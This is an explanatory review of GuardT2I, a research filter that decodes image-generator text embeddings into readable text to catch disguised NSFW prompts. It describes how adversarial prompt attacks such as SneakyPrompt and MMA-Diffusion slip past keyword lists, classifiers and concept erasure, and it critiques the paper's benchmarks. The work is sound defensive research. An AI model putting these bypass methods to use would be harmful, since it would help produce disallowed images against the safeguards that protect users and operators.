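# GuardT2I: catching disguised unsafe prompts to image generators by translating embeddings back into text

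## Why prompt filters miss disguised requests

GuardT2I is a filter for text-to-image models, which generate pictures from typed descriptions. It is designed to block adversarial prompts, which look harmless or meaningless to a filter but still produce NSFW ("not safe for work") images, meaning sexual, violent or otherwise disallowed content. Yijun Yang, Ruiyuan Gao, Xiao Yang, Jianyuan Zhong and Qiang Xu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, first posted the paper, *GuardT2I* (2024), in March 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year.

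### From typed prompt to picture

Yang and colleagues ran their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-source generator. It follows the latent diffusion design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, called the guidance embedding, which steer what the image will show. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks for text and images. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to place a caption and its image close together in one shared space (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Disciplined Diffusion*). The encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), marks the start and the end, and pads the result to a fixed length. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every prompt becomes a grid of 77 tokens with 768 numbers for each (Qi,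 Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeGuider*).

The drawing starts from random noise, in a compressed form of the image rather than in pixels. A network called a U-Net estimates how much of the current state is noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, 50 times in the GuardT2I tests. At each step the U-Net takes in the guidance embedding through cross-attention, layers that let each region of the unfinished picture draw more on some tokens than on others. It makes two estimates, one with the user's embedding and one with the embedding of an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

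ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + g · [ε(z, e) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the unfinished image, e is the guidance embedding, ∅ is the empty prompt, and g is the guidance scale, which Yang and colleagues set to 7.5. A decoder then expands the cleaned-up result into pixels.

The parts of an image generator that come after the text encoder work from the prompt's embedding and have no access to the typed words. If two prompts have nearly the same embedding, they produce nearly the same picture from the same starting noise, even if their wording is very different. As a harmless example, "a sofa under a window" and "a couch beneath a window" should produce much the same room. But the encoder returns an embedding for any string, including gibberish, and its training on captions doesn't set aside a neutral region for gibberish, so a string that no person would write can have an embedding close to that of an explicit sentence.

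The first stage is more complicated in newer generators, but the logic is the same. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger Stable Diffusion model with a second text encoder, and the Flux.1 model pairs CLIP with a different encoder called T5. Any filter that works from the guidance embedding has to fit the encoders of the model it protects.

### What the disguised prompts look like

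Yang and colleagues test on prompts from five earlier projects, and these differ a good deal.

I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") is a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) published with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The prompts are readable descriptions by real users, collected from the prompt-sharing site lexica.art, and cover seven themes: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Few contain explicit words, and only about 1.5% count as toxic when judged as text. The GuardT2I paper calls them hand-crafted adversarial prompts, which is a little misleading, because Schramowski and colleagues wanted to measure how often a generator produces inappropriate images from real-world prompts, and many of the users may have had no filter in mind. Many of the prompts are also fairly mild. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues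 (2025) compared prompt collections for their benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, only 32% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, compared with 74% for their own set. So when a filter passes an I2P prompt, the resulting image would often have been harmless.

SneakyPrompt, from a separate group, starts with 200 unsafe prompts and replaces the sensitive words, leaving the rest of each sentence recognisable. Accounts differ on how natural the results are. Qi and colleagues group SneakyPrompt with I2P among attacks that keep the language fluent, while *T2I-RiskyPrompt* classes SneakyPrompt's substitutes as pseudowords.

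The other three sets, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, contain machine-optimised strings. A typical string mixes word fragments, stray symbols and unrelated real words without forming a sentence, though in published examples a suggestive fragment sometimes survives. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper on a rival defence, describes MMA-Diffusion's strings as matching an explicit request inside the text encoder, and Ring-A-Bell and P4D as collections of prompts that still work on models whose makers have tried to remove unsafe content. The same paper warns that robustness against one family of attacks may not carry over to another, so a single average across the sets can be misleading.

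One of the test sets comes from MMA-Diffusion, whose first author, Yijun Yang, and co-authors Gao and Xu also helped build GuardT2I.

### The existing defences and where they leak

The simplest defence is a list of forbidden words. Companies disclose little about their safeguards, but Liu, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Latent Guard* (2024) that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to rely on such lists, and that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 combined one with a language model and an image classifier. Lists work well when prompts contain the forbidden words. On the plainly worded prompts of *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a risky image for 79% of prompts with no filter and for 12% with a keyword list, the best result of any single filter in the comparison. The benchmark's makers wrote that list to cover their own categories, which gave it an advantage. When they disguised the same prompts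 with MMA-Diffusion, the list let risky images through in many categories.

Text classifiers, such as OpenAI's Moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the open-source Detoxify, go further and judge the whole prompt. They learn from labelled examples of harmful text, so they cover only the kinds of harm that were labelled. Yang and colleagues add that they don't explain their decisions. Gibberish does not defeat all of them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion did worse against an open-source text classifier than against any other filter. Fluent prose written by language models got past that classifier when it described the risky subject through metaphor.

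A third kind of filter ignores the prompt and inspects the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's built-in Safety Checker, for instance, withholds images that it classes as NSFW. No wording can fool it directly, but it can act only after the image has been generated, and an operator can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues found, for example, that lexica.art's own generator returned images that the checker would have withheld. Pictures also seem to be harder to judge than prompts. The two image filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* let through risky images for 66% and 51% of prompts, and each did well on some themes and badly on others.

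Concept erasure changes the generator instead of guarding it. The best-known method, ESD ("Erased Stable Diffusion"), retrains the U-Net against a frozen copy of itself. In the account in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the frozen copy estimates the noise once with the unwanted concept and once without it, and the edited model learns to aim for

ε*(x) − η · [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)]

where ε* is the frozen copy's estimate, x the noisy image, c the concept and η the strength of the push. This is the guidance formula from above with the sign reversed: a prompt for the concept now steers away from it. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) leaves the weights alone and does something similar while sampling. It adds a third noise estimate, conditioned on a written list of unsafe subjects, and pushes the image away from that estimate wherever the user's prompt would lead towards it.

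ESD removes only the concept its operator names, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for ignoring related concepts. The version in the GuardT2I tests erased only "nudity", so it does nothing to prevent images of violence or self-harm. ESD and SLD also affect every image. Qi and colleagues show ordinary prompts that produce pictures different from what the user asked for, and Schramowski and colleagues, who developed SLD, call it a balancing act between removing content and leaving the picture unchanged. Yang and colleagues say that, for these reasons, online services seldom use erasure.

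### The disguise is in the text, not in the embedding

An adversarial prompt looks different from an explicit one, but its embedding inside the generator must carry the same meaning, or the generator would not draw the unsafe image. The attacker can therefore change the wording much more freely than the embedding. Yang and colleagues train a language model to turn the embedding back into readable text, and GuardT2I blocks the request if that text contains words on a blocklist or differs too much from what the user typed.

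Other groups have built on the same idea. Liu and colleagues also compare the text encoder's output with a list of banned concepts, and Zhang and colleagues base *Disciplined Diffusion* on the claim that disguised prompts leave traces in that output. Qi and colleagues measured this most directly by comparing the embeddings of three groups of prompts, using only the 768 numbers for the end marker. On a scale where 0 means two groups have the same distribution, fluent disguised prompts scored 0.496 against ordinary ones, and MMA-Diffusion's strings scored 0.993.

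That supports the idea of looking at the embedding. It gives weaker support to the stronger claim that a disguised prompt's embedding matches that of a plain unsafe one. In the same comparison, the two unsafe groups were 1.000 apart, further than either was from the ordinary prompts. Part of the gap may come from subject matter, since one group covered seven themes and the other only sexual content. But the machine-made strings probably also stand apart partly because of their strangeness rather than their meaning.

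Unsafe images can also come from harmless prompts. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts containing only a country's name and the word "body". Across 50 countries, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. They trace this to the web images in the training data. A perfect translation of such a prompt's embedding would return the same harmless text, so a filter that compares the two texts would not flag it. The observation behind GuardT2I fits machine-optimised strings best and I2P prompts least.

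### How to score a filter

Most prompt filters score each prompt and block those on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, a hypothetical filter might rate how suspicious each prompt is, from 0 to 1, in a set of 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary prompts.

| Block above | Adversarial prompts blocked (true-positive rate) | Ordinary prompts blocked (false-positive rate) | Adversarial prompts let through (bypass rate) |
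|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 2% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 55% | 1% |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, so one row on its own is a poor basis for comparing two filters. FPR@TPR95 compares filters at the same catch rate. It is the false-positive rate (FPR) at the threshold where a filter catches 95% of adversarial prompts, so lower is better. Here it is 20%.

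AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, measures a filter's performance across all thresholds. If every adversarial prompt is paired with every ordinary one, making 10,000 pairs, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the adversarial prompt has the higher suspicion score. Random guessing would score 50%, a perfect filter 100%, and the invented filter about 95%.

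A filter can have an AUROC of 95% and still block one ordinary prompt in five when it is set to catch nearly all adversarial prompts. These false alarms are more of a problem in real use, where adversarial prompts make up less than half of traffic. If one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, the 0.3 threshold would block about 210 ordinary prompts for each adversarial one. Yang and colleagues also report AUPRC, which depends on the mix of prompts in the test because it is based on precision, the share of blocked prompts that are adversarial.

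Attack success rate (ASR) needs the most care because papers define it differently. Suppose the invented filter runs at a threshold of 0.5, 12 of the 100 adversarial prompts get through, and 6 of those produce an unsafe image. The bypass rate is 12%. The ASR is also 12% if getting past the filter counts as success, but 6% if the prompt must produce an unsafe image. Qi and colleagues use the first definition for filters and the second for erasure methods in the same table. When Yang and colleagues test an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, they multiply the bypass rate by the share of passed prompts that yield an NSFW image. They also set GuardT2I's threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, rather than at 95% detection, to compare it with ESD and SLD. At that setting, the invented filter would catch between 70 and 88 of the 100 attacks.

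How often a filter wrongly flags harmless prompts depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe from harmless terms by their embeddings. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms absent from its training data and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms. It wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe ones, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts.

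## How to build and run GuardT2I

The conditional language model (c·LLM) is the only one of GuardT2I's three parts that needs training. It translates a guidance embedding into readable text, called the prompt interpretation. The Verbalizer is a word list, and the Sentence Similarity Checker is an existing model that Yang and colleagues use unchanged. To train the c·LLM, a builder needs a large collection of captions and the image generator's text encoder.

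### The training data

Yang and colleagues sampled 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a public set of 600 million captions for images on the web. They ran each caption through Stable Diffusion's text encoder to get its guidance embedding. The c·LLM is trained to write the original caption when given the embedding, so the data needs no manual labelling. The training set contains no adversarial prompts, so the c·LLM doesn't learn to recognise any particular attack.

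Yang and colleagues deliberately left the captions unfiltered. The c·LLM can name sexual or violent content only if its training captions describe such content. Without those captions, it would probably translate an explicit embedding into the nearest innocent sentence, and the Verbalizer would find nothing to flag. The Sentence Similarity Checker might still catch a gibberish prompt, because the innocent sentence would have little to do with it, but a fluent, innocent-looking prompt would be harder to catch. The paper doesn't give the share of unsafe captions in the sample or test a c·LLM trained on filtered captions, so it's unclear how many unsafe captions the method needs.

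A captioning model called BLIP wrote the LAION-COCO captions. According to The Decoder's *LAION's new dataset shows how AI can help with AI training*, BLIP produced 40 candidates per image, one CLIP model picked the best five, and a second CLIP model chose the final caption. The captions tend to be plain descriptions, such as "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat." People who use image generators often add artists' names, camera terms and strings of style words, which were probably less common in the c·LLM's training data.

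### Training the translator

The c·LLM is a decoder, a language model that writes each token based on the ones before it. It has 24 transformer blocks and represents each token internally with 1,024 numbers, called hidden dimensions. Its 434 million parameters make it small for a language model. Yang and colleagues started from a public pretrained model, so it could already write English. They added a cross-attention layer to every block to bring in the guidance embedding. A final layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

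Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁; e)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the true caption, y₀ marks the start, e is the guidance embedding and θ stands for the model's weights. At each position, the loss depends on the probability the c·LLM gave the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.7, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

Yang and colleagues train the c·LLM with teacher forcing, so it always receives the true beginning of the caption, even where its own prediction was wrong. Suppose the caption starts "a rose pattern with". The c·LLM has to predict "pattern" from the embedding and "a rose". If it assigns a higher probability to "garden", the loss is higher, but its next prediction still starts from "a rose pattern", so an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the example.

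In use, the c·LLM has no true caption to follow, so it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. This is a known weakness of teacher forcing, and it may explain why some interpretations repeat phrases. Given a prompt about the view from a porch, the c·LLM wrote "of a house" and "with mountains" twice each and broke off mid-phrase, though the result still scored 0.90 for similarity. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggest a variant called mixed cross-entropy loss as a possible improvement.

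Training the c·LLM took 50 passes through the 10 million captions, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. This used about 768 GPU-hours on Nvidia RTX 4090 cards, which is 32 days on one card, or four days on eight if the work divides evenly. The two versions of the paper give different batch sizes: 128 captions per weight update in the first and 1,024 in the NeurIPS version. Training would take about 3.9 million updates with the smaller batch and 490,000 with the larger, so anyone who repeats it should check which batch size suits the learning rate.

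### How the embedding enters the model

An attention layer compares each of its queries with a set of keys and uses the match to mix a set of values. It returns one row of numbers per query. In most decoders, the queries come from the text written so far, and the keys and values come from the condition, which here is the guidance embedding. Each new word can then draw on the relevant part of the embedding. The equation in the GuardT2I paper has the embedding as the query instead:

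Attention(e, K, V) = softmax(e Kᵀ / √d) · V

The paper's diagram shows the same arrangement. If built exactly this way, the layer would return one row per token of the embedding instead of one per word of the interpretation, so its output would not line up with the rest of the block. A builder could add steps to fix that, but the paper doesn't describe any.

Yang and colleagues published the GuardT2I weights under the permissive MIT licence as a 1.82 GB file, together with a configuration file and a CLIP tokenizer. At four bytes per number, the weights file holds about 455 million values, close to the 434 million in the paper. In the README for their code, they tell users to download the weights, enter the file paths in lines 134–137 of evaluation.py, and run the script. The instructions don't cover attaching the filter to a live image service. Yang and colleagues also offer the training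 captions with precomputed CLIP features, in three files of 2, 4 and 4 million examples.

The weights are tagged "bert-generation", a standard model type in Hugging Face's software library. Its documentation page, *BertGeneration*, gives default sizes of 24 layers and 1,024 hidden dimensions, the same as the c·LLM. When this model type is used as a decoder, the condition supplies the keys and values, as is usual, so the paper's equation may simply have the roles swapped. However, the tag identifies only a family of models, and the README doesn't explain how the script passes in the embedding. Anyone rebuilding the c·LLM from the paper alone would do better to start with the usual arrangement.

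The paper is also unclear about the shape of the embedding. Yang and colleagues write e as a single vector, but Stable Diffusion uses a sequence of 77 vectors. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) explains that CLIP's training concentrates on the vector for the end marker, while Stable Diffusion spreads its attention over the whole sequence. A c·LLM that received only the end-marker vector could therefore miss content that affects the picture. Using all 77 vectors is safer but takes more storage. At two bytes per number, 10 million prompts take up about 1.2 terabytes, compared with 15 gigabytes for single vectors. A builder can avoid the storage by computing the embeddings during training, since the text encoder never changes.

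### Checking a prompt

For each request, GuardT2I works as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the typed prompt into a guidance embedding, as it would without a filter, and the generator starts drawing.
2. The c·LLM translates the embedding into a prompt interpretation.
3. The Verbalizer looks for listed words in the interpretation. If it finds one, GuardT2I stops the drawing and records an NSFW prompt.
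4. If not, the Sentence Similarity Checker compares the interpretation with the typed prompt. If the score is below a threshold s, GuardT2I stops the drawing and records an adversarial prompt.
5. Otherwise the drawing continues.

In step 2, the first version of the paper uses beam search with a width of four. The c·LLM keeps the four most probable partial sentences, extends each by one token, keeps the best four again, and finally returns the most probable sentence.

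The checker in step 4 is Sentence-BERT, a public model that turns texts into vectors. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A paraphrase can therefore score highly even if few of its words match.

One of the paper's ordinary prompts is for "an image of a birthday gift certificate". The c·LLM returned "an image of a gift certificate for a birthday". This output contains no listed word, and its similarity to the prompt is 0.98, so the request passes at any threshold up to 0.98.

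One of the disguised prompts describes a woman in shorts sitting on a chair, seen from the side, in the style of a named illustrator. The c·LLM's version also has a seated figure and shorts, but describes the figure as nude. The Verbalizer blocks the request because of that word. The similarity between the two texts is only 0.37, so the second check would also have stopped the request at any threshold above that.

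The user didn't explicitly ask for nudity and may not have wanted any. The c·LLM may have learned to associate the illustrator's name or the pose with nude pictures. A prompt interpretation is better evidence of what the generator might draw than of what the user intended.

Each check also catches prompts that the other misses. If a user openly types an explicit request, a good translation will match it closely, so the similarity score will be high and only the Verbalizer can stop it. Only the similarity score can catch a string of gibberish that the c·LLM translates into a sentence with no listed word.

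### What the operator decides

The Verbalizer's list is the easiest part to change, because new words take effect without retraining. The paper describes a list of 25 words, but the printed version has 24 entries, including one duplicate and at least two misspellings. Almost all are sexual, apart from general labels such as "nsfw" and "18+". Yang and colleagues say they focused on pornography. With this list, only the similarity score can catch violence, hate or self-harm, so an operator who cares about those subjects has to add words for them. The best words to add are ones the c·LLM would write, usually the plain vocabulary of captions.

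Some entries will also block innocent prompts. "Breast" is on the list and the Verbalizer applies no threshold, so it would block a prompt for grilled chicken breast if the c·LLM translated it correctly. The paper doesn't specify whether the Verbalizer matches only whole words. If it also matches letters inside longer words, "sex" would block a prompt for a landscape in Sussex.

The threshold s controls the other check, and Yang and colleagues don't recommend a value for it. In the paper's examples, ordinary prompts score between 0.90 and 1.00 and disguised ones between 0.01 and 0.37. A threshold that separates these examples easily may not work as well on other prompts, because the examples were picked as illustrations and rare words can push an ordinary prompt into the gap between the two groups.

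An operator can set the threshold by running several thousand ordinary prompts through the filter and finding the score that, say, 5% of them fall below. The Verbalizer will also block some ordinary prompts, so the overall false-positive rate should count both checks. The prompts should come from the service's own users. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the unused part of LAION-COCO, and the c·LLM may reproduce its captions more faithfully than the prompts people type. A threshold that wrongly blocks 5% of captions could therefore block a larger share of real requests.

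Yang and colleagues recommend storing the interpretation of each refused prompt as the reason for the refusal. Moderators can use these records to improve the word list, study new kinds of attack, audit decisions and explain refusals to users. But if users are shown the full interpretation, an attacker could use it to see how close a disguise came to working.

### Running cost

Yang and colleagues timed the parts on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre GPU.

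| | Parameters (millions) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| c·LLM | 434 | 0.033 |
| Sentence Similarity Checker | 104 | 0.026 |
| GuardT2I in total | 538 | 0.059 |
| Safety Checker (image filter) | 290 | 0.129 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,016 | 17.803 |

GuardT2I runs alongside the generator, so it doesn't delay the picture as long as it finishes first. The generator takes 17.8 seconds to run 50 steps, or about 0.36 seconds per step, and GuardT2I flags or clears the prompt during the first step. A blocked request therefore uses very little compute. The filter does need extra memory, because it adds about half as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has.

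The paper also describes GuardT2I as roughly 300 times faster than the Safety Checker at responding to an adversarial prompt. GuardT2I takes 0.059 seconds, while the Safety Checker takes 17.932 seconds because that figure includes 17.803 seconds to generate the image. The image check itself takes 0.129 seconds, about twice as long as GuardT2I. The comparison is fair as a measure of the computing wasted on a blocked request, but most of the difference is image generation time.

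The advantage shrinks with a faster generator. Z-Image-Turbo, one of the newer models in Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026), finishes in about eight steps. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's speed per step, that would take 2.8 seconds, and the advantage would fall to about 50 times. The 17.8 seconds may also cover four pictures, since Yang and colleagues made four per prompt throughout their evaluations. If so, the advantage would be smaller for a service that makes one at a time.

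Operators should also time the c·LLM themselves. It runs once for every token it writes, so producing a ten-token interpretation in 0.033 seconds would leave only about three milliseconds per token. The paper doesn't report how long the interpretations behind this figure were, or whether the c·LLM processed several prompts at once. Interpreting long prompts on a cheaper GPU could take noticeably longer, though probably still much less time than generating the image.

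### Using another text encoder

The c·LLM can translate only the embeddings of the text encoder it was trained with. Each encoder learns its own way of representing concepts, so two encoders will embed the same prompt differently even if their vectors are the same length. A c·LLM trained on one encoder would produce nonsense from the other's embeddings, and the similarity score would then be low for almost every prompt, safe or unsafe.

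Text encoders vary a good deal, even within one family of image generators. Qi and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a larger version of CLIP, from the OpenCLIP project, than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does. *oboro* (2025), a paper on another image generator, explains that the designers of models such as Flux.1 added T5 because CLIP struggles with complicated sentences, and that some recent generators use decoder-only language models as their text encoders.

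To move GuardT2I to one of these models, a builder has to run the captions through the new encoder, adjust the c·LLM's cross-attention layers to fit the new embedding size, and retrain the c·LLM. Retraining takes roughly another 768 GPU-hours if the model and data stay about the same size. The builder can reuse the word list and Sentence-BERT but has to choose a new threshold, because the new c·LLM will make different mistakes. A generator with two encoders needs a c·LLM that takes both embeddings as input. If the c·LLM translated only Flux.1's CLIP embedding, it could miss content that reaches the picture through T5.

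The c·LLM doesn't need retraining if only the parts of the generator after the text encoder change. For example, a customised Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a new U-Net and the original text encoder produces the same embedding for a given prompt as the original model, so the existing c·LLM still works.

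## What the authors' tests show

Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six sets of adversarial prompts. They compared it with five text moderators and two concept-erasure methods, ESD and SLD. Three of the moderators are commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and the other two, Detoxify and NSFW-text-classifier, are open source.

The sets differ greatly in size. MMA-Diffusion supplied 1,000 prompts and SneakyPrompt only 91, all of which had already made Stable Diffusion produce NSFW images. I2P appears twice, as the general set and as I2P-Sexual, a selection of 200 prompts with sexual themes. The paper doesn't give sizes for Ring-A-Bell and P4D, but most of its percentages for them are consistent with 285 and 240 prompts, respectively. The averages weight every set equally, so one SneakyPrompt prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from MMA-Diffusion.

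### The ordinary prompts

For ordinary prompts, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled LAION-COCO captions left over from training, matching the number of adversarial prompts in each set. They explain this in the first version of the paper but not in the NeurIPS version or the README. The results for the four original adversarial sets are the same in both versions, so the ordinary prompts presumably are too. Ring-A-Bell and P4D appear only in the NeurIPS version, and their ordinary prompts probably came from the same source.

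These test captions closely resemble the training captions because the same models wrote both. *LAION COCO* (Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues, 2022) describes their style as that of MS COCO, an older collection of captioned photographs. They are also short, averaging 8.99 words according to *BLIP3-KALE* (2024), a paper on a later caption dataset. The c·LLM should therefore reproduce them well and raise few false alarms, an advantage the other moderators didn't have.

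The I2P results are especially hard to interpret because people typed the I2P prompts, while the ordinary prompts used for comparison are captions written by a machine. A filter could score well just by telling the two styles apart. Harmless prompts from the same people would have been a better comparison, but the tests don't include any.

Some of the "ordinary" captions may not be harmless, either. LAION-COCO contains some NSFW text, and Yang and colleagues don't mention removing it from the test. If any of the filters correctly flagged an NSFW caption, that would be counted as a false positive.

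### GuardT2I against the text moderators

OpenAI-Moderation was the strongest competitor on average. The table shows both filters' results in percent.

| Adversarial prompts | GuardT2I AUROC | OpenAI AUROC | GuardT2I FPR@TPR95 | OpenAI FPR@TPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86 | 98.50 | 6.50 | 4.40 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86 | 73.02 | 6.59 | 40.20 |
| I2P-Sexual | 93.05 | 91.93 | 25.50 | 35.50 |
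| I2P | 92.56 | 84.60 | 34.96 | 59.09 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 99.91 | 99.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| P4D | 98.36 | 95.68 | 41.67 | 25.42 |
| Average | 96.77 | 90.51 | 19.26 | 27.55 |

GuardT2I's main advantage is consistency. Its AUROC never falls below 92%, while OpenAI-Moderation's drops to 73% on MMA-Diffusion. Yang and colleagues attribute that drop to a classifier's fixed decision boundaries, which can handle prompts similar to its training data but may fail on unfamiliar ones. SneakyPrompt leaves most of each sentence readable, so it gives a text classifier much more context than MMA-Diffusion's strings do.

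Much of GuardT2I's average lead comes from MMA-Diffusion, a test set that shares authors with GuardT2I. Without it, the average false-positive rates would be 21.8% for GuardT2I and 25.0% for OpenAI-Moderation.

On SneakyPrompt, OpenAI-Moderation is very slightly ahead on both measures. Of the 91 ordinary prompts in the test, it wrongly blocked four (a false-positive rate of 4.40%) and GuardT2I blocked about six. With so few prompts, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 11% for OpenAI-Moderation and 2% to 14% for GuardT2I. The catch rate is also uncertain, because the 95% threshold depends on the four or five of the 91 adversarial prompts that are hardest for a filter to catch.

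Yang and colleagues used one fixed random seed and report no error bars, but they argue that GuardT2I's lead is too large to be due to chance. Their argument is convincing for MMA-Diffusion, where the two AUROCs are 26 points apart, but less so for SneakyPrompt, where the result is close to a tie.

When every filter has to catch 95% of adversarial prompts, GuardT2I has the fewest false positives on only three of the six sets. OpenAI-Moderation does better on SneakyPrompt and P4D, and Amazon's Comprehend does better on MMA-Diffusion, with a false-positive rate of 4.95%. But Comprehend wrongly blocks more than 80% of ordinary prompts on P4D and both I2P sets. The other four moderators' average false-positive rates range from 49.59% for Comprehend to 79.33% for NSFW-text-classifier, so none is close to GuardT2I overall.

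Yang and colleagues also broke down the I2P results by theme, and GuardT2I's AUROC was above 90% for each of the five themes they show. OpenAI-Moderation did well on violence and worse on illegal activities, while Microsoft's service and NSFW-text-classifier were near 50%, the level of random guessing. Yang and colleagues point out that some of these tools mainly target pornography. The comparison therefore partly reflects what each tool was designed to block.

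### Which check does the work

Yang and colleagues also ran the Verbalizer and the Sentence Similarity Checker separately on the four original sets. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Adversarial prompts | Both checks | Similarity alone | Verbalizer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 97.86 | 97.39 | 53.30 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 98.86 | 97.17 | 80.20 |
| I2P-Sexual | 93.05 | 91.42 | 53.25 |
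| I2P | 92.56 | 92.41 | 51.85 |
| Average | 95.58 | 94.60 | 59.65 |

The similarity score does nearly all the work. Adding the word check raises the average by about one point.

The Verbalizer outputs only yes or no, so its AUROC equals 50% plus half the gap between its catch rate and its false-positive rate. On SneakyPrompt, its AUROC of 53.30% corresponds to a gap of 6.6 points, or six prompts out of 91. On MMA-Diffusion, the gap is about 60 points. Judging by the published examples, the c·LLM's translations of the MMA-Diffusion prompts often contain a listed word.

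The I2P-Sexual result is more surprising, because the gap is only 6.5 points, or 13 prompts out of 200, even though nearly every word on the list is sexual. The c·LLM therefore seldom translates these prompts into openly sexual language, and GuardT2I catches most of them because the translation doesn't match the original. The mismatch could come from a hidden meaning in the embedding, or it could occur because the c·LLM, trained on nine-word captions, reproduces long prompts full of style words poorly. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that most images from I2P prompts were harmless, which suggests that GuardT2I flags many of these prompts for their style. If so, it would also flag many harmless prompts from the same users.

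The machine-made strings raise a similar doubt. A low similarity score may show only that a prompt is gibberish, since no fluent sentence would resemble it. A simpler filter could detect gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is according to a language model. Yang and colleagues list perplexity among the existing defences when they compare features such as interpretability, but they don't report results for it. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the translation adds on MMA-Diffusion.

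The Verbalizer is probably more useful in practice than in these tests, which use only prompts that Yang and colleagues class as disguised. The tests leave out the openly explicit requests that only the Verbalizer's word list can stop.

### GuardT2I against concept erasure

ESD and SLD don't block prompts, so Yang and colleagues compare them with GuardT2I by attack success rate (ASR). They set GuardT2I to a 5% false-positive rate and test SLD at two strengths. They leave out the general I2P set because their version of ESD erases only nudity.

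| Adversarial prompts | GuardT2I | ESD | SLD, medium | SLD, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 9.89% | 28.57% | 58.24% | 41.76% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 10.20% | 66.7% | 85.00% | 80.82% |
| I2P-Sexual | 26.4% | 36.25% | 39.10% | 30.12% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 3.16% | 98.60% | 98.95% | 97.19% |
| P4D | 8.75% | 79.16% | 80.51% | 73.75% |
| Average | 11.68% | 61.86% | 72.36% | 64.73% |

GuardT2I has the lowest ASR on every set, although its lead over the stronger version of SLD on I2P-Sexual is less than four points.

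The paper doesn't define attack success rate (ASR) for this comparison. For ESD and SLD, an attack presumably succeeds if the generator draws an unsafe image. GuardT2I's numbers look more like bypass rates, the share of adversarial prompts that get past the filter. On SneakyPrompt, for example, it misses 9.89% of adversarial prompts at a 5% false-positive rate and 5% at a 6.5% false-positive rate, which would be a normal trade-off for one filter at two thresholds. If they are bypass rates, the comparison somewhat understates GuardT2I's protection, because some of the prompts that pass would produce harmless images.

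Other parts of the comparison favour GuardT2I. Ring-A-Bell and P4D collect prompts that still work on models with erased concepts, so ESD and SLD were bound to do badly on them. On the other three sets, GuardT2I's average ASR is still much lower than ESD's, at 15.5% compared with 43.8%. GuardT2I also refuses one ordinary prompt in 20 at this setting, while ESD and SLD refuse none.

Erasing unsafe concepts from an image generator should make its ordinary images worse. Yang and colleagues measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), and CLIP-Score, which rates how well a picture fits its prompt (higher is better). ESD had a better FID than GuardT2I, 49.24 against 52.10, and an almost identical CLIP-Score, 0.1501 against 0.1502. Both versions of SLD did slightly worse than GuardT2I on both measures. GuardT2I doesn't alter the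 pictures it allows, so there is a strong case that it is harmless even without these scores. But the scores don't show that ESD damages ordinary images, and the comparison doesn't include Stable Diffusion without any defence.

### Errors in the reported figures

The text of the NeurIPS version gives GuardT2I's averages as 98.36% for AUROC, 98.51% for AUPRC and 8.75% for ASR. These are the results for P4D alone, which is the last column before the averages in the table. The correct averages are 96.77%, 96.16% and 11.68%. The text also overstates how consistent GuardT2I's lead is. OpenAI-Moderation has a higher AUPRC on SneakyPrompt and I2P-Sexual, and a higher AUROC on SneakyPrompt.

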